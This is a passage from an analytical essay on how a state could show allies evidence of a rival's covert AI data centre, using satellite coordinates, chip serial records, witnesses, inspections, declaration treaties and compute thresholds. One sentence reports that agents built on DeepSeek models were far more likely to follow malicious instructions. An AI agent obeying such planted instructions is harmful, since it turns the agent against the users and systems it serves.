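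Several signals from one source are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the accuser presents a power estimate, a shipping record and an intercepted message, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 64 and the ally should be 88 per cent confident in the accusation. But if all three come from one agency, and there is a 5 per cent chance that something has misled it about all of them, the combined ratio is about 9.3 and the ally should be only 51 per cent confident.

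### Coordinates and records

The easiest way to make the evidence more convincing is to publish the site's coordinates, so that anyone can buy a commercial satellite picture of it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such pictures as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. Publishing the coordinates also makes forgery harder, since any company that photographs the same site can expose a doctored image.

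Publishing coordinates mostly reduces the deceit part of d, and only for the claim that the hardware exists. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it". Publishing a location also tells the accused state which site to empty or disguise. And outside analysts may find an innocent explanation that the accuser missed, which would benefit everyone except the accuser.

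Serial numbers and financial records can be stronger evidence. For example, the borrower wrote down the serial number from Shanghai to get a loan, before anyone had made an accusation, so an ally that distrusts Washington has little reason to doubt it.

Records can also reveal that chips are missing. Epoch AI has used indictments and press investigations to estimate how much compute smugglers have taken to China. In one case, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. If the counts are right, a gap like that is good evidence of diversion, but it does not show where the chips went or what they are computing. Smugglers can also learn from published records what to conceal, such as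 serial numbers in loan documents.

### Witnesses

An insider can say what the chips are for, which coordinates and invoices can't establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. Three use technology in or around the chips, much of which nobody has built or properly tested. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The paper treats satellite pictures as a less robust supplement to all six.

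Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A state can spy without its rival's consent, but third parties find the results harder to verify.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding the world with disinformation and noise. The CIA recruits human sources, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Human sources can also lie, as the Iraqi engineer did.

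An accuser can reduce that risk by asking the witness for something outsiders can check. Suppose an engineer says that the site will shut down for repairs on the 14th of next month, and thermal satellite images show it cooling that day. Someone inventing the story would have had about one chance in thirty of guessing the date. But the most convincing details are often the most dangerous to publish, because the fewer people who knew them, the more easily the accused state can work out who talked.

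### Raw data and error ranges

Allied analysts could examine evidence that is too sensitive for the public, and an ally that has done its own calculation is no longer relying only on Washington's word. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes allied coordination on Chinese AI as limited and ad hoc. It recommends that the State Department meet a core group of allies every month to share information.

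Regular meetings would let allied analysts practise on ordinary sites before they had to judge an alarming one. To form independent opinions, they would need the original pictures, shipping data and calculations rather than a shared briefing. Sharing this material would mean more people could leak it. The accuser would also have to accept that its allies may disagree, as the Norwegian seismologists did over Lop Nur.

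Publishing an error range is easier. It shows the audience how wrong the estimate could be, and it protects the accuser's credibility later, because an estimate of 70,000 to 150,000 chips is still correct if the site turns out to hold 80,000. But a range also makes the accusation sound weaker. An ally might hear "somewhere between GPT-4 and four times GPT-5" and conclude that the accuser doesn't know what it is talking about.

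Even with a range for the number of chips, the ally still does not know d. The accuser would also have to say how often its methods raise false alarms. If a program searched pictures of 100,000 large industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them as data centres, it would raise 1,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and nearly all of those are presumably innocent. So even if the program found every one of them, most of its leads could still be worthless.

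### Demonstrating a comparable model

Evidence about computing power doesn't show that the hidden model is dangerous. To help show that, an accuser could build a model with about as much compute and demonstrate it to allied officials, perhaps by having it break into a copy of their ministry's network. The officials would learn far more from the demonstration than from a figure in FLOP.

Remler wants something similar for models that Chinese companies have released. He proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each release, and that the Energy Department run a classified testing programme. He also argues for judging what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, however far behind American models they are. In one of his examples, testers needed access to DeepSeek's models to find that agents based on them were 12 times more likely than American ones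 to follow malicious instructions.

How much a demonstration reveals about a secret model depends on how closely the demonstrated model resembles it. The likely size of the slide's training run spans a factor of 14, and an accuser would be tempted to demonstrate a model from the top of that range. Even models of the same size can differ in ability. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its early stages.

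The demonstration would also prove that the accuser has a dangerous model of its own, which might make allies more worried about the accuser.

### Drawings and reconstructions

Most people don't know what a rooftop fan can reveal about the chips inside a building. A cutaway drawing can show them how electricity enters the building, passes through the racks and leaves as heat, and why more racks need more cooling. An ally who understands this can ask sensible questions, such as whether the cooling units might serve something else. Without the drawing, the ally may dismiss a sound inference as guesswork.

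An artist drawing the inside of a suspected data center has to guess at the details if nobody has seen it. Forty rows of racks look like something a witness counted, but the number may come from dividing the building's estimated power by the power each rack needs. Powell's drawings had the same problem, because they made a machine described by one man look like something known to exist.

It would help if drawings of a suspected covert data centre used solid lines for what a camera recorded and dotted lines for what analysts inferred, with the source of each inference beside it. A second drawing could show the same building as an ordinary cloud data centre. If the two drawings differ only in their captions, the audience can see that the exterior proves little about what the building is used for.

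### What disclosure teaches the other side

Every remedy that lets an audience check the evidence also lets the accused state study it. If officials explain that cooling units revealed a site, the state may put the next site's units indoors or have the site share them with a factory. A state that knows what its rivals measure can also feed them false signs. According to AI Frontiers, a state might spread disinformation to seem less advanced than it is and so avoid sabotage.

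The damage from disclosure shows up mainly in later cases. Suppose that d, the chance of seeing the evidence when there is no project, is 0.02, and that disclosure cuts the chance of a real project producing the evidence from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. An ally who initially puts the chance of a hidden project at 10 per cent and then sees the evidence still reaches 69 per cent. But an empty search becomes less reassuring, because an ally who sees nothing should now put the chance at 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before the disclosure.

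How much a government gives away by disclosing evidence depends on how it gathered that evidence. Epoch AI has already published a method for estimating power from cooling units, so a government reveals little by using the same technique. Revealing an intercepted message could end years of access. Koopmanschap and Barten note that concealment can suppress the signals that eavesdropping and geophysical sensors pick up.

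Tracking chips from the factory would lose less of its value if the method became public, because a state that knew inspectors were watching the suppliers would still have nowhere else to buy. TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Was it declared?

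An international agreement requiring states to declare every large collection of AI chips could help an accuser more than any of these remedies. An ally shown evidence of a suspected site could then start by checking whether it had been declared, instead of having to judge whether it was dangerous.

The declaration would lower d by removing innocent explanations. Suppose, as before, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival would have a site like this for ordinary commercial reasons. If nine out of ten ordinary sites were declared, the chance of an undeclared one would be only 2 per cent, and the same picture would leave the ally 82 per cent confident instead of 31 per cent. The accuser could also answer "you do it too" by pointing to the broken promise, provided it had declared its own sites.

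*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would move AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that they were present and check how they were being used. According to the paper, this should be straightforward for the largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. It cites the precedent of START I, the American-Soviet nuclear weapons treaty, which involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

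An agreed threshold would also make rough estimates more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set one. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and another proposal would ban them above 10²⁵. The other two would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵. The slide's run probably used between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an unlicensed run of that size would break all four sets of rules. The accuser would not need to know where in that range the true figure fell, but would still have to show that a run had taken place.

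Outsiders could judge whether a site exceeds a limit on the chips themselves without knowing what it is computing, because they can estimate its processing speed from its electrical power. The draft treaty would monitor anything larger than 16 H100s, and two of the other proposals include limits on processing speed.

### Inspectors

Inspection rights would let the accuser ask to see inside a suspected site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. An international body modelled on the IAEA could carry them out, so allies would not have to rely on inspectors from the accusing state.

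Counting a site's chips is easier than showing what they were used for. To show that a declared site is not training a forbidden model, its owner could log what every chip did, and inspectors could rerun samples of the work to check the log. The owner would then argue that the unaccounted-for hours were too few for a violation. At the site on the slide, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million of them at 40 per cent utilisation, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 97 per cent of the chip-hours before they could rule out such a run. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of checking difficult, partly because both sides would have to trust the computers used for the reruns.

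An accused state's refusal to let inspectors in could itself be evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a violation, and note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. Everyone can see a refusal and understand it without technical knowledge. But an innocent state might also refuse, to stop inspectors from stealing its models. If guilty states refused 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 30 per cent, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only 3. If inspections protected secrets well enough that only 3 per cent of innocent states refused, the ratio would rise to 30.

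Even a strict agreement would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks 98.5 per cent of existing chips could be tracked down under an American-Chinese deal. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, so the other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000, enough to fill the slide's building three times. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The group says it is still very uncertain about this analysis.

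### Where to draw the line

All of this assumes that states can agree on what to forbid. Many proposals for "red lines" would forbid dangerous abilities or uses, which are closer to what people fear than a number of chips but much harder to define. The World Economic Forum (2025) concedes that a ban on AI "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends.

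Hendrycks's example of a red line is fully automated AI research, which he thinks rivals could notice and sabotage. MIRI objects that a state could approach the line by handing slightly more of the research to AI each time, so that no single step would justify a response. It also thinks this line comes far too late, because a permitted use, such as AIs writing software, would be very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

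A limit that depends on what AIs are doing and how much humans are still helping would be almost useless to an accuser. The accuser would have to prove both things about the AIs inside a building, and the accused state could dispute both. A limit on chips, which MIRI prefers, would be easier to explain to an ally.

But MIRI also says that a good red line is one a state has to cross before it can do what its rivals fear, and a limit on chips only meets that standard for a while. It would catch large but harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that had become efficient enough to stay under it. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in a little over two years 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days what the slide's 100,000 can do now. States would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities, and satellites start to miss data centres smaller than roughly 10,000 H100s.
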